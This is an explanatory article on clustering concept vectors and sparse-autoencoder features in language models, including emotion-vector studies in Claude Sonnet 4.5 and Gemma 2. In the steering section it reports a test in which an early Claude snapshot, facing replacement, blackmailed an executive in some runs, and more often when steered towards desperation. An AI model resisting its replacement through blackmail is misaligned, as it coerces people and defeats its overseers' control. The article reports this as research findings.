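# Clustering the concepts a neural network has learned: what the groups show and when they mislead

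## Concept vectors, their names and the ways to group them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each layer, the network computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work internally, call this list the activation. Much of their work relies on the observation that many human concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. For example, the activation lies further along one direction when the text is about fear, and further along another when the text is in French. A concept vector is such a direction, taken to represent one concept. The word "concept" is used loosely here, and *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines it only as a quality that an input may or may not have.

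Current methods produce thousands of concept vectors, far too many to inspect one at a time, so researchers sort them into groups. A group of learned concepts is called a meta-cluster, or cluster for short. If its members look like variants of one broader concept (for example, contracts, statutes and court rulings), the cluster is called a feature family.

Such groups often look sensible, but it is hard to know why. The network may organise its activations that way. The grouping could also come from regularities in the text the researchers used, the wording of the descriptions they attached to the concepts, or the clustering algorithm, since most algorithms return groups whether or not the data contain any.

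### Where the vectors come from

The older route starts from labelled examples. A researcher collects texts that express a concept, averages the network's activations over them, and subtracts the average over all the concepts under study:

$$v_c=\bar a_c-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c'=1}^{C}\bar a_{c'}$$

Here $\bar a_c$ is the mean activation for concept $c$ and $C$ is the number of concepts. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this at the AI company Anthropic for 171 emotion words in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had their model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 1,200 short stories per emotion across 100 topics. They averaged its activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then removed from each vector the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

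The subtraction is necessary because activations in these networks cluster around one dominant mean direction (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*), so raw averages for fear and for joy would point almost the same way. But it also makes the similarity of "afraid" and "sad" depend on the rest of the list. Adding fifty more unhappy words would shift the mean and with it every cosine in the map. The subtraction also makes the vectors sum to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is exactly $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of concepts. That is −0.09 for twelve concepts and a negligible −0.006 for 171.

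A paired design avoids this. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) defines the vector as the average difference in activation over $K$ pairs of texts, $v=\frac{1}{K}\sum_i\big(a(T_i^{*})-a(T_i)\big)$, where $T_i^{*}$ has the behaviour of interest and $T_i$ does not. Anything the two texts in a pair share cancels out, and no other concept enters the calculation.

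Both versions find only concepts that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network, trained to rebuild the activations of the large one as a sum of a few directions from a big learned dictionary. For an activation $a(x)$ on input $x$, its encoder and decoder compute

$$h_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(a(x)-b_d)+b_e\big)_i,\qquad \hat a(x)=b_d+\sum_{i=1}^{m}h_i(x)\,d_i .$$

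The encoder, with weights $W$ and bias $b_e$, produces $m$ numbers, and the ReLU function sets the negative ones to zero. The resulting number $h_i(x)$ is how strongly unit $i$ fires. The decoder multiplies each $h_i(x)$ by a fixed vector $d_i$, the decoder direction, and sums these vectors and a bias $b_d$ to get the reconstruction $\hat a(x)$. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping few units active on any input, either by penalising firing or by letting only the $k$ strongest units fire (a "TopK" SAE).

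A feature is one unit, made up of its rule for firing and the direction it adds. The dictionary is much larger than the activation. Some of the SAEs that Zhang and Wang evaluated have 131,072 features for the 768 numbers in an activation of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Dictionaries are this large because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks pack more concepts into an activation than it has dimensions, so that a single neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts.

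Every feature has two vectors, its row of encoder weights and its decoder direction, and researchers who cluster features usually use the decoder direction. One reason, given by Zhang and Wang, is that the encoder weights cannot reliably align with a meaning. The encoder has to keep a feature inactive on nearly all inputs, which pushes the feature's encoder weights almost perpendicular to the mean activation. The decoder direction is what the feature contributes when it fires.

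A feature's decoder direction doesn't show how often the feature activates. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn the correct decoder direction while the matching encoder unit is almost never among the k most active units, which are the only ones TopK keeps. A map based on decoder directions alone will place such a feature in its cluster just like one that activates often.

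### How a feature gets its description

A vector built from labelled examples has a name from the start, but an SAE feature has only an index number. At this scale, a language model names the features by writing a short description of what makes each one fire.

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, published a widely usable version of the procedure in July 2024. The describing model receives passages in which the feature fires, with the firing tokens marked, and describes what they have in common. The group estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

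Researchers test a description by having a second model use it to make predictions. In "detection", the model sees a mix of passages and picks out those in which the feature fires. In "fuzzing", every passage has marked tokens, some of them wrongly marked, and the model identifies which markings are correct. In the older "simulation" test, the model predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

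These checks let through descriptions that are too broad. For example, if a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" is too broad, but it will pass because randomly drawn passages where the feature doesn't fire seldom contain the word. This is a small inaccuracy for a single feature, but it is worse for clustering, because several features that fire on "stop" in different contexts may all get the same description and look like duplicates.

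EleutherAI found that descriptions written only from the passages where a feature fired most strongly were too narrow and failed on passages where it fired more weakly. Some features have no describable trigger. One fired on various function words and punctuation marks, and its role became clear only when the describing model was also given the next tokens that the feature made more likely, "her", "she" and "herself".

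Zhang and Wang have since run a stricter test on more than 600 SAEs. Their judge, again a language model, reads a feature's description and ranks three passages by how strongly the feature fires on them. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six. The judge was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share of total activation, and 64.1% for the others. The descriptions therefore carry a good deal of information, but more than a third of the rankings were wrong, whether because of poor descriptions or mistakes by the judge.

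### Four ways for two concepts to be similar

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) sets out three measures of similarity for comparing SAEs trained from different random seeds. The formulas work equally well for two features $j$ and $k$ of one dictionary. All decoder directions have length one.

*Direction.* The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the decoder directions:

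$$s_{\mathrm{dec}}(j,k)=\langle d_j,d_k\rangle$$

Decoder cosine similarity takes little compute because it needs the SAE's weights but no text. It shows whether two features write in similar directions. As *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) stresses, it gives no evidence on whether they fire on the same tokens or whether one changes the other.

No fixed cosine value counts as "similar". Cosines between random directions in $n$ dimensions scatter around zero with a spread of about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.036 for $n=768$, so even 0.15 can be meaningful. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares 22 features for word beginnings such as "a", "ab" and "ac" in two SAEs of different sizes. The median cosine between these features was 0.14 in the SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008 in the one with 131,072, which also allowed twice as many features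 to fire at once. A threshold low enough to group these features in the smaller SAE would miss most of them in the larger one.

*Co-activation.* This is the tendency of two features to fire together:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k)=\frac{\mathbb E[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[h_j^2]\,\mathbb E[h_k^2]}}$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over a body of text. The value runs from 0, for features that never fire together, to 1, for features that always fire in proportion. Because the formula does not subtract the average firing of each feature, independence does not give zero. Two unrelated features that each fire, always at the same strength, on a fraction $p$ of tokens have a co-activation of $p$. This is harmless for rare features. For two that fire on half of all tokens it produces 0.5 out of nothing, and such features will tend to glue clusters together. The measure also belongs to the text as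 much as to the features, and a different corpus gives different values for the same SAE.

*Effect on the output.* Let $F$ be the part of the network from the activation onwards, ending in the logits, the scores for each possible next token. Removing feature $j$ on input $x$ changes the output by $e_j(x)=F\big(a(x)-h_j(x)d_j\big)-F\big(a(x)\big)$. The causal similarity compares these changes:

$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}(j,k)=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\langle e_j,e_k\rangle\big]}{r_j\,r_k},\qquad r_i=\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[\|e_i\|^2\big]}$$

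Here $r_i$ is the typical (root-mean-square) size of the change caused by removing feature $i$. This measure takes the most compute, because the later layers have to be run for every removal.

*Description similarity* is the cosine between the text embeddings of two concepts' descriptions. An embedding is a vector that a separate language model assigns to a text according to its meaning. Zhang and Wang, for instance, use sentence-BERT, which turns each description into 384 numbers. The network under study affects the result only through what the describing model captured in the descriptions. Suvorikova and colleagues leave this measure out of their scope.

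*SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for writing feature descriptions, measures how often features with dissimilar directions get similar descriptions. It takes the 10% of feature pairs with the lowest decoder cosines and computes what share of them rank in the top 10% for description similarity. That share would be 10% if directions and descriptions were unrelated.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026) use a hybrid method in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. They represent a feature by the activations on the tokens where it fires most strongly, each weighted by firing strength. The distance between two features is the least total effort needed to move one weighted set of activations onto the other. They built this measure for features from different layers, where a cosine between decoder directions compares vectors from two different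 spaces.

Direction, co-activation and output effect are each a cosine $s$ between unit-length vectors (for co-activation, the vector is the feature's whole firing record), so each gives a distance through $\text{distance}^2=2-2s$. Any clustering algorithm that accepts distances will run on all three, so it is easy to forget that they measure different things.

### Same direction, never together

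A short proof by Suvorikova and colleagues shows how different they can be. It uses two small constructions, and in both the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly, so poor training cannot explain the difference.

Suppose first that the activation always lies along one unit vector $g$, so that $a=zg$, with a strength $z\ge 0$ that varies from input to input, sometimes above 2 and sometimes not. Give two features the same decoder direction, $d_j=d_k=g$. Let feature $j$ fire with strength $z$ only when $z\le 2$, and feature $k$ with strength $z$ only when $z>2$. The sum $h_jg+h_kg$ then always equals the original activation, $zg$. The decoder cosine is 1, but the co-activation is 0 because the product $h_jh_k$ is zero on every input.

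Now suppose the activation is $a=z(g_1+g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular, and two features with decoder directions $g_1$ and $g_2$ both fire with strength $z$. The reconstruction is again exact. The decoder cosine is 0, while the co-activation is $\mathbb E[z^2]/\sqrt{\mathbb E[z^2]\,\mathbb E[z^2]}=1$.

So neither measure limits the other. Both situations are possible, but trained SAEs should not produce them equally often. Zhang and Wang observe that an SAE can merge two features that fire identically into one with the summed direction, which reconstructs the activation just as well with fewer active features. Training therefore discourages the perpendicular pair. It does not discourage the pair with a shared direction, because only one of those features fires at a time and the sparsity penalty is the same as for a single feature.

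Some features have similar directions but rarely fire together. In an SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. In the test text, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the activation at positions where neither feature was firing, and the resulting changes in the output had a cosine similarity of 0.943. Clustering by direction groups these two features, whereas clustering by co-activation separates them. Across many SAEs, 21.5% of the pairs with closely aligned directions fired at largely separate positions.

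Two well-known behaviours of SAEs systematically produce the same conflict. One is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. In the idealised model of Suvorikova and colleagues, the narrow features all have the same direction as the broad one, but each activates on a separate share of its inputs. Any two of them therefore have a cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 0.

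In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over its role. In one model of absorption, the two features start with perpendicular directions and sometimes fire together. After absorption they never fire together, but the specific feature's direction now contains part of the general one. If the two contributed equally where they overlapped, the cosine between their directions rises from 0 to 0.71. Absorption therefore makes the features more similar by cosine and less similar by co-firing, even though the underlying concepts haven't changed.

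### What goes into a causal similarity

The effect on the output again connects direction and co-activation. Suvorikova and colleagues show this connection by linearizing, that is, treating the rest of the network as if its output changed in proportion to the activation. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output score changes with each number in the activation. Removing feature $j$ subtracts $h_jd_j$ from the activation, so for small removals the output changes by about $-h_jJd_j$.

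The inner product of two such changes is $h_jh_k\langle Jd_j,Jd_k\rangle$. If $J$ is the same for every input, the term $\langle Jd_j,Jd_k\rangle$ is a constant and comes out of the average, which leaves $\mathbb E[h_jh_k]$. Dividing by the sizes of the two effects gives

$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}^{\mathrm{lin}}(j,k)=\rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k)\cdot\frac{\langle Jd_j,Jd_k\rangle}{\|Jd_j\|\,\|Jd_k\|}.$$

Linearized causal similarity is the co-activation of two features multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the later layers transform them. Since a cosine never exceeds 1, the causal similarity never exceeds the co-activation. Features that never fire together therefore score zero, no matter how similar their effects would be.

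With equal firing strengths, the co-activation of "the" and "whose" would be $7/\sqrt{316\times 57}$, about 0.05, and that would cap their linearized causal similarity. Zhang and Wang measured a much higher cosine between the effects, 0.943, but they added both directions at the same places, so they measured something close to the right-hand factor on its own. "Similar effect on the output" can mean either the linearized causal similarity or the right-hand factor, and a researcher who clusters by effect has to choose one.

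The transformed cosine can also differ greatly from the plain one. Perpendicular directions may have identical effects if the later layers respond to both in the same way, and nearly parallel directions may have opposite effects. The second case occurs, for example, when $d_j$ and $d_k$ are proportional to $u+\epsilon v$ and $u-\epsilon v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors and the later layers do not respond to $u$. For $\epsilon=0.1$, the plain cosine is 0.98 and the transformed cosine is −1.

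*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against relying much on the assumption of a constant $J$. If $J$ were constant, a feature's effects on the output would all lie along a single line and differ only in strength. Using SAEs with about 65,000 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many different contexts and examined the resulting changes in the output. Few features had one consistent direction of effect.

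Features tied to a stored fact, such as the country a city is in, more often had structured effects, though these were usually spread over several directions. Features involved in an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, had diffuse effects, which makes sense because the word to copy differs each time. The factorization is best used to list the factors that contribute to a causal similarity, since it is not a safe shortcut for computing one.

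### The algorithms and their settings

With a similarity in hand, the analyst still has to choose a clustering algorithm, and four kinds are in common use.

K-means places $K$ centres among the vectors, assigns every vector to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It suits compact, roughly round groups of similar size. Every vector is put in a cluster, even if it fits none of them well. The analyst chooses $K$ and the number of random starts.

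*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) uses spherical k-means, the variant for unit-length vectors, to cluster the decoder directions of SAEs trained on medical image models. It uses the same $K$ for every model, because a model with more features would otherwise have more chances to match by luck. That is a good reason for choosing a $K$, but it is unrelated to how many groups there are.

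Agglomerative clustering starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one remains. The merges form a tree, which the analyst cuts at a chosen height to get clusters. The method suits data with nested groups, but it produces a tree even when the data has no such groups. The analyst also chooses the linkage, the rule for measuring the distance between two clusters. Using the nearest pair of members tends to produce long chains of vectors whose ends have little in common, while using the average distance or the farthest pair gives tighter groups.

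Spectral clustering represents the vectors as nodes in a network whose links are weighted by similarity. The algorithm computes a few leading eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the links, uses them as new coordinates, and usually runs k-means on those coordinates. The assumption is that a group has many strong links inside it and few to the outside, whatever its shape. Because the method uses only similarities, it is well suited to co-activation. The analyst chooses how to turn similarities into links, how many weak links to drop, and the value of $K$.

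Density-based methods such as DBSCAN treat a cluster as a crowded region with emptier space around it. They need no $K$ and leave isolated vectors unassigned, which is useful when a dictionary contains many oddities. DBSCAN's settings are a radius and the number of neighbours within it that count as a crowd, while HDBSCAN, a later version, mainly needs a minimum cluster size. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most concept vectors are nearly perpendicular, hence all about 1.41 apart, so no region is clearly crowded. Analysts often compress the vectors to a few dimensions first, but the compression has its own settings and distortions.

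The silhouette score, one of two scores often used to report clustering results, needs no labels. For each vector, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The vector's silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the score is the average over all vectors. It approaches 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and is negative when vectors are closer to a neighbouring cluster than to their own.

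The silhouette score depends on the choice of distance. Suppose the cosine similarity between two vectors is 0.14 if they are in the same cluster and 0 if they are not. The silhouette is then 0.14 with $1-\cos$ as the distance, but about 0.07 with Euclidean distance. A positive score doesn't prove that clusters exist, because k-means will split even data without clusters into groups that score above zero.

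Adjusted mutual information compares two groupings of the same items. Mutual information, $\mathrm{MI}$, measures how much knowing an item's group in grouping $U$ tells one about its group in grouping $V$. It rises by accident as groups become smaller and more numerous, so the adjusted version subtracts the value expected from random groupings with the same group sizes:

$$\mathrm{AMI}(U,V)=\frac{\mathrm{MI}(U,V)-\mathbb E[\mathrm{MI}]}{\tfrac12\big(H(U)+H(V)\big)-\mathbb E[\mathrm{MI}]}$$

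Here $H$ is the entropy of a grouping, the information needed to specify an item's group. The score is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It measures agreement with people if $V$ is a set of human labels, and stability if $V$ comes from a second run of the same algorithm with a different seed, number of clusters or dictionary. Stability is the extent to which the same groups return after such a change. A grouping that scores high on one of these measures may score low on the other.

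### Three claims that a cluster can support

The modest claim is that clusters help people navigate a model's features. Tracing a model's computation on one prompt can yield a diagram with hundreds of features, and researchers have long merged similar ones by hand to make it readable. Cao and colleagues automate the merging. For this purpose, it hardly matters if a different algorithm would have grouped the features differently, as long as readers find what they are looking for.

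A stronger claim is that the clusters match human categories. Testing this requires an outside standard and a score such as adjusted mutual information, and even then the match may come from the text. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the protocol behind the emotion vectors on newly written stories, but replaces the network's activations with averaged static word vectors, which are fixed for each word whatever the context. These averages still picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51% of stories, compared with 8.3% by chance, even though the story writer was told not to name the emotion. If simple word statistics already separate emotions this well, finding human emotion categories among a network's vectors is weak evidence about the network in particular.

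SAE features can also fail to match human judgments. People find some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests whether such ratings track the overlap between the sets of SAE features that fire for each item. The correlations were weak in all the models, layers and types of SAE tested, and not much stronger than those for the raw activations.

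The most ambitious claim about a cluster is that the network uses it as a unit, and no similarity score can establish that. *WriteSAE* (2026) reports an example from an SAE trained on the internal memory of a small Qwen model. The 316 working features fell into two classes according to how closely they matched the model's own updates to that memory, and two classes fit clearly better than one by a standard statistical criterion. But when each feature was substituted for the model's own update, the success rate was 91.4% in one class and 89.0% in the other, so the geometric division made no detectable difference in this test of function ($p=0.24$).

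Sofroniew and colleagues changed their model's stated preferences by adding one emotion vector at a time. This is good evidence that the individual vectors affect those preferences, but not that a cluster of them acts as a unit. To show that it does, an experimenter would have to replace one member with another and find that the output hardly changes, or remove the whole cluster and find an effect that removing an equally large random set of features does not have.

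## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 2

Emotions are a convenient first case because researchers name each vector before computing it, so there is no description-writing model that could blur two concepts together. Psychologists have also long collected people's ratings of emotion words, which provide an outside standard for comparison. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues published the experiment that others now build on. Two later studies repeat its geometric part on Google's Gemma 2 models, whose weights are public, and add controls that help test where the groups come from.

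### From 171 words to ten groups

The experiment starts from a list of 171 words. Most name ordinary emotions, such as "afraid" and "proud", but the list also includes "sleepy", "stubborn" and "valiant". Many of the words are near-synonyms, with separate entries for "happy", "joyful", "cheerful", "delighted", "elated" and "jubilant".

Claude wrote 12 stories per emotion word on each of the 100 topics, for a total of 205,200, each roughly a paragraph long. The stories deal with situations such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice or a neighbour wanting to install a fence. Claude was prompted to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting, and never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym.

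Sofroniew and colleagues recorded the activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, averaged them from the fiftieth token onward, and subtracted the mean over all emotions. Because every emotion has the same topics in the same numbers, the subtraction also cancels whatever the topics contribute on average.

For the cleaning with neutral text, the team took dialogues without emotional content and computed the principal components of the activations on them, the perpendicular directions of greatest variation. They kept the top $p$ components $u_1,\dots,u_p$, enough to explain half the variance, and removed from each emotion vector its part along those directions:

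$$\tilde v_c=v_c-\sum_{k=1}^{p}\langle v_c,u_k\rangle\,u_k$$

This made the token-by-token readings less noisy, though the qualitative findings held without it.

Among the resulting vectors, fear is close to anxiety, joy to excitement, and sadness to grief. Joy and sadness have a negative cosine, so they lie on opposite sides of the average emotion on the list, but their raw activations need not point in opposite directions.

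The team then ran k-means with several numbers of clusters and presented the result for ten. One group contains joy, excitement and elation, another contains sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third contains anger, hostility and frustration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the groups, so the same model wrote the stories, supplied the activations and labelled the result. The names don't affect which emotions are in each group, but a fluent label can make a group look tidier than it is. The two-dimensional map of the groups can have the same effect, because such maps distort distances.

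Sofroniew and colleagues judge the groups by how well they fit intuitive taxonomies of emotion, and they describe the groups they get with ten clusters as interpretable. If they chose ten for that reason, interpretability cannot also be evidence that the network has ten groups.

The team also built two sets of vectors from dialogues, one for the speaker's emotion and one for the other participant's. The two sets point in nearly perpendicular directions, so the vector for "afraid" as the speaker's emotion has almost nothing in common with the vector for "afraid" as the listener's. Yet the similarities among the 171 emotions are much the same in both sets. This may be because the network arranges emotions in one consistent way wherever it represents them. But both sets also use the same labels, and the similarities would match anyway if text about fear resembles text about anxiety whoever is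 speaking.

### What the human ratings test

Principal component analysis of the emotion vectors gives two main axes. The first explains 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explains 15% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. Psychologists call these dimensions valence (how pleasant a state is) and arousal (how intense it is), and often treat them as the main dimensions of human emotion.

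Sofroniew and colleagues compared the axes with ratings that the psychologists James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977, which cover 45 of the 171 words. The correlation is 0.81 between position on the first axis and rated valence, and 0.66 between position on the second axis and rated arousal.

These are good correlations, but they test the axes and not the ten groups. Respondents rated each word on a scale and did not sort the words into groups. Emotions spread evenly over the plane of valence and arousal could match the ratings perfectly, and k-means would still divide them into ten groups. The two axes also account for only 41% of the variance, so much of what separates the groups may lie in directions that the ratings don't measure. A direct test would ask people to sort the same 171 words into groups and then measure how well their groups agree with the network's.

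Sofroniew and colleagues call this geometry unsurprising. They expect that a simple text-embedding model, applied to the stories or even to the emotion words alone, might show similar structure. They treat the clusters and axes as a sanity check that the vectors encode something meaningful about emotion. In the more ambitious part of their work, they add the vectors to the activations and observe the effects.

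### Steering with one vector at a time

In one experiment, Claude chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the team converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. They then added each of 35 emotion vectors in turn while Claude processed half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Vectors whose activation correlated more strongly with the scores before steering also changed the scores more when added ($r=0.85$).

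Another experiment used a fictional scenario in which the model, working as an email assistant, learns that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation size raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" at the same strength reduced it to zero.

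The preference results could come mostly from the valence axis, since "blissful" and "hostile" differ mainly in how pleasant they are. Valence alone does not explain the blackmail results, because adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail.

Both experiments show the effects of single vectors, so they don't test the clusters. If a cluster functions as a unit in the network, two vectors from the same cluster should have more similar effects than two vectors from different clusters with an equally high cosine similarity. The pairs must be matched on cosine because nearly parallel vectors will nearly always have similar effects, whether or not a clustering algorithm groups them together.

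### The same recipe in another company's model

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, September 2026) applied the published method to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has about 27 billion parameters and no training as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 from the same prompt. Hollowell then recorded Gemma's activations at layer 31 of 46.

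The axes in Gemma 2 are similar to those in Claude. The first explains 26.7% of the variance and the second 13.4%, and their correlations with the human ratings are 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Only 45 words had ratings, so the 95% intervals are wide, from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Both intervals contain Claude's values.

Hollowell noticed that in Anthropic's plot of the 45 rated words, a visible gap separates the most pleasant emotions from the rest, while in Gemma the positive emotions blend gradually into the others. Such a gap is better evidence for a real cluster than any k-means output. But Hollowell judged this gap by eye from a published plot with so few points, and it seems to be absent in Gemma.

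To compare groupings, Hollowell used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts pairs. The 171 emotions form $N=14{,}535$ pairs. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that the first grouping puts together, $B$ the number that the second puts together, and $S$ the number that both do. Then

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-AB/N}{\tfrac12(A+B)-AB/N}$$

where $AB/N$ is the number of shared pairs expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

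Over 50 random seeds, pairs of k-means runs on the same Gemma vectors had an average adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.686 and a minimum of 0.467. The grouping that Hollowell lists in full has families of 4 to 32 emotions, with 1,730 pairs of emotions that share a family. For two groupings with those family sizes, an ARI of 0.686 means that about 72% of the pairs that one run puts together are also together in the other, while the rest depend on where the algorithm started.

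Gemma's groups matched Claude's at an average of 0.660 over the same seeds, though the run listed in full scored only 0.547. A Gemma grouping agrees with Claude's nearly as well as with another Gemma grouping, so switching to another company's model seems to change the groups little more than rerunning k-means does.

Some families are much more stable across seeds than others. Joy, anger and fear are the most stable, and they also match Claude's groups best. The two models' joy families share 83% of their combined members, their anger families 68% and their fear families 63%. The words that move most between runs include "infatuated", "embarrassed", "restless" and "bored". "Infatuated" has only one strong tie, to "aroused", and weak ties to warm, self-conscious and joyful words, so its family is close to arbitrary.

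The firm families contain many near-synonyms. In Gemma, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987, and those for "joyful" and "happy" have one of 0.977. Such pairs also behave almost identically on ordinary text. When Hollowell ran 47,274 documents through the model and listed the 20 passages that activated each vector most, the lists for "frightened" and "scared" had 19 passages in common. Eight of ten joy vectors activated most strongly on the same token, a digit in an anonymised name in one chat log. For these words, the cluster is closer to one concept measured many times than to a set of related concepts.

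A family can also contain emotions with very different effects. Gemma's largest family, with 32 members, includes both "sad" and "desperate". In Claude, adding the "sad" vector reduced the rate of blackmail, while adding the "desperate" vector more than tripled it. The two may well share a cluster in Claude too, since Hollowell reports that Claude's cluster of despair and shame spans Gemma's low-mood and guilt families. If they do, cluster membership is a poor guide to a vector's effect on behavior.

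### Most of the groups are there before the first layer

A language model first looks up each token in a table of learned vectors, called static token embeddings. Like the static word vectors mentioned earlier, these embeddings don't depend on context. Hollowell built a second set of emotion vectors from these embeddings instead of the activations. The stories, the averaging from the fiftieth token and the subtraction stayed the same, and the neutral components came from the embeddings of the neutral dialogues. These vectors depend on which tokens the stories contain and how often, but not on their order.

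| Measure, Gemma 2 27B base | Token embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of first axis with valence ratings | 0.479 | 0.720 |
| Correlation of second axis with arousal ratings | 0.179 | 0.668 |
| Variance on first and second axis | 23.1%, 14.5% | 26.7%, 13.4% |
| Cosine of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Agreement with the similarity table of layer 31 | 0.882 | 1 |
| Agreement with the ten groups of layer 31 (ARI) | 0.481 | 0.686 between seeds |

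This is the strongest evidence so far that Anthropic's caveat was right. An ARI of 0.481 is below the usual agreement between two seeds at layer 31, but slightly above the lowest, 0.467. By the same arithmetic as before, just over half of the pairs that share a family at layer 31 already share one in the embeddings. The full similarity table barely changes through the first 22 layers, then moves quickly towards its later form between layers 22 and 26.

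The baseline removes the network's processing of context but keeps what the network learned in its embedding table. Google trained that table together with the rest of the model, and near-synonyms have similar entries because they occur in similar text. So the groups may still be part of the network's representation in a broad sense. But the baseline rules out the interpretation that the ten groups come mainly from the deep layers inferring what a character feels.

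Arousal is the exception, because its correlation is weak in the embeddings and strong at layer 31. Hollowell concludes that the network has to build this axis itself. That may be right, but the score uses only the second component, so it would miss arousal captured by any other. At layer 26, for example, the second component alone has a correlation with arousal of only 0.41 in absolute value, while the second and third combined reach 0.71. A fairer comparison would use several components to predict arousal in both the embeddings and the layers, then measure how much the layers add.

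The arousal axis also depends on which words go into the analysis. When Hollowell recomputed the components from random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between the second component and arousal fell to 0.43. Because of this drop and the axis's instability in the earlier layers, Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, even though the correlation at layer 31 is almost identical to Claude's.

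### Cohesion and self-agreement in six models

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, October 2026), a follow-up, extends the measurements to six Gemma 2 models. They come in three sizes, with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each with a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which Google trained further to follow requests. Hollowell ran the same stories through all six.

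The embedding result holds in all the models. Vectors from the token embeddings correlate with valence ratings at 0.48 to 0.51 and with arousal ratings at only 0.13 to 0.18. The arousal correlations are not statistically significant in any model. In the four smaller models, however, the valence correlation is close to zero until the neutral components are removed, so this cleaning step brings valence to the leading component. It also lowers the arousal correlation.

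Hollowell gives two scores for the ten families. Cohesion is the share of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, that belong to its own family, averaged over all 171 emotions. Self-agreement is the average ARI between k-means runs on the same vectors with 20 different seeds.

| Model | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation | Cohesion | Self-agreement (± standard deviation) |
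|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 0.711 | 0.499 | 0.706 | 0.717 ± 0.092 |
| 2B tuned | 0.764 | 0.363 | 0.749 | 0.711 ± 0.075 |
| 9B base | 0.715 | 0.577 | 0.748 | 0.695 ± 0.069 |
| 9B tuned | 0.777 | 0.554 | 0.758 | 0.656 ± 0.083 |
| 27B base | 0.720 | 0.668 | 0.756 | 0.695 ± 0.077 |
| 27B tuned | 0.772 | 0.578 | 0.755 | 0.691 ± 0.078 |

Hollowell reads the two scores as a sign of "soft but stable" families, in which neighbours mostly stay together while the boundaries shift. That is a fair description of what k-means returns. The scores also change little with model size or instruction tuning, so the groups cannot come from assistant training.

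Cohesion shows that the families reflect local similarity. It is 0.756 in the 27B base model, compared with about 0.12 if the emotions were assigned at random to families of the same sizes. But k-means produces above-chance cohesion even on data without clusters, and the same is true of the silhouette score. Cohesion also rises when there are fewer, larger families, and it is 1 when there is only one.

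The cohesion score is also misleading for small families. In the 27B base model, "droopy", "sleepy", "sluggish" and "tired" form a family with a cohesion of only 0.28, which Hollowell counts among the loosest. But each word has only three other family members that could appear among its ten nearest neighbours, so 0.28 is close to the maximum possible score of 0.30.

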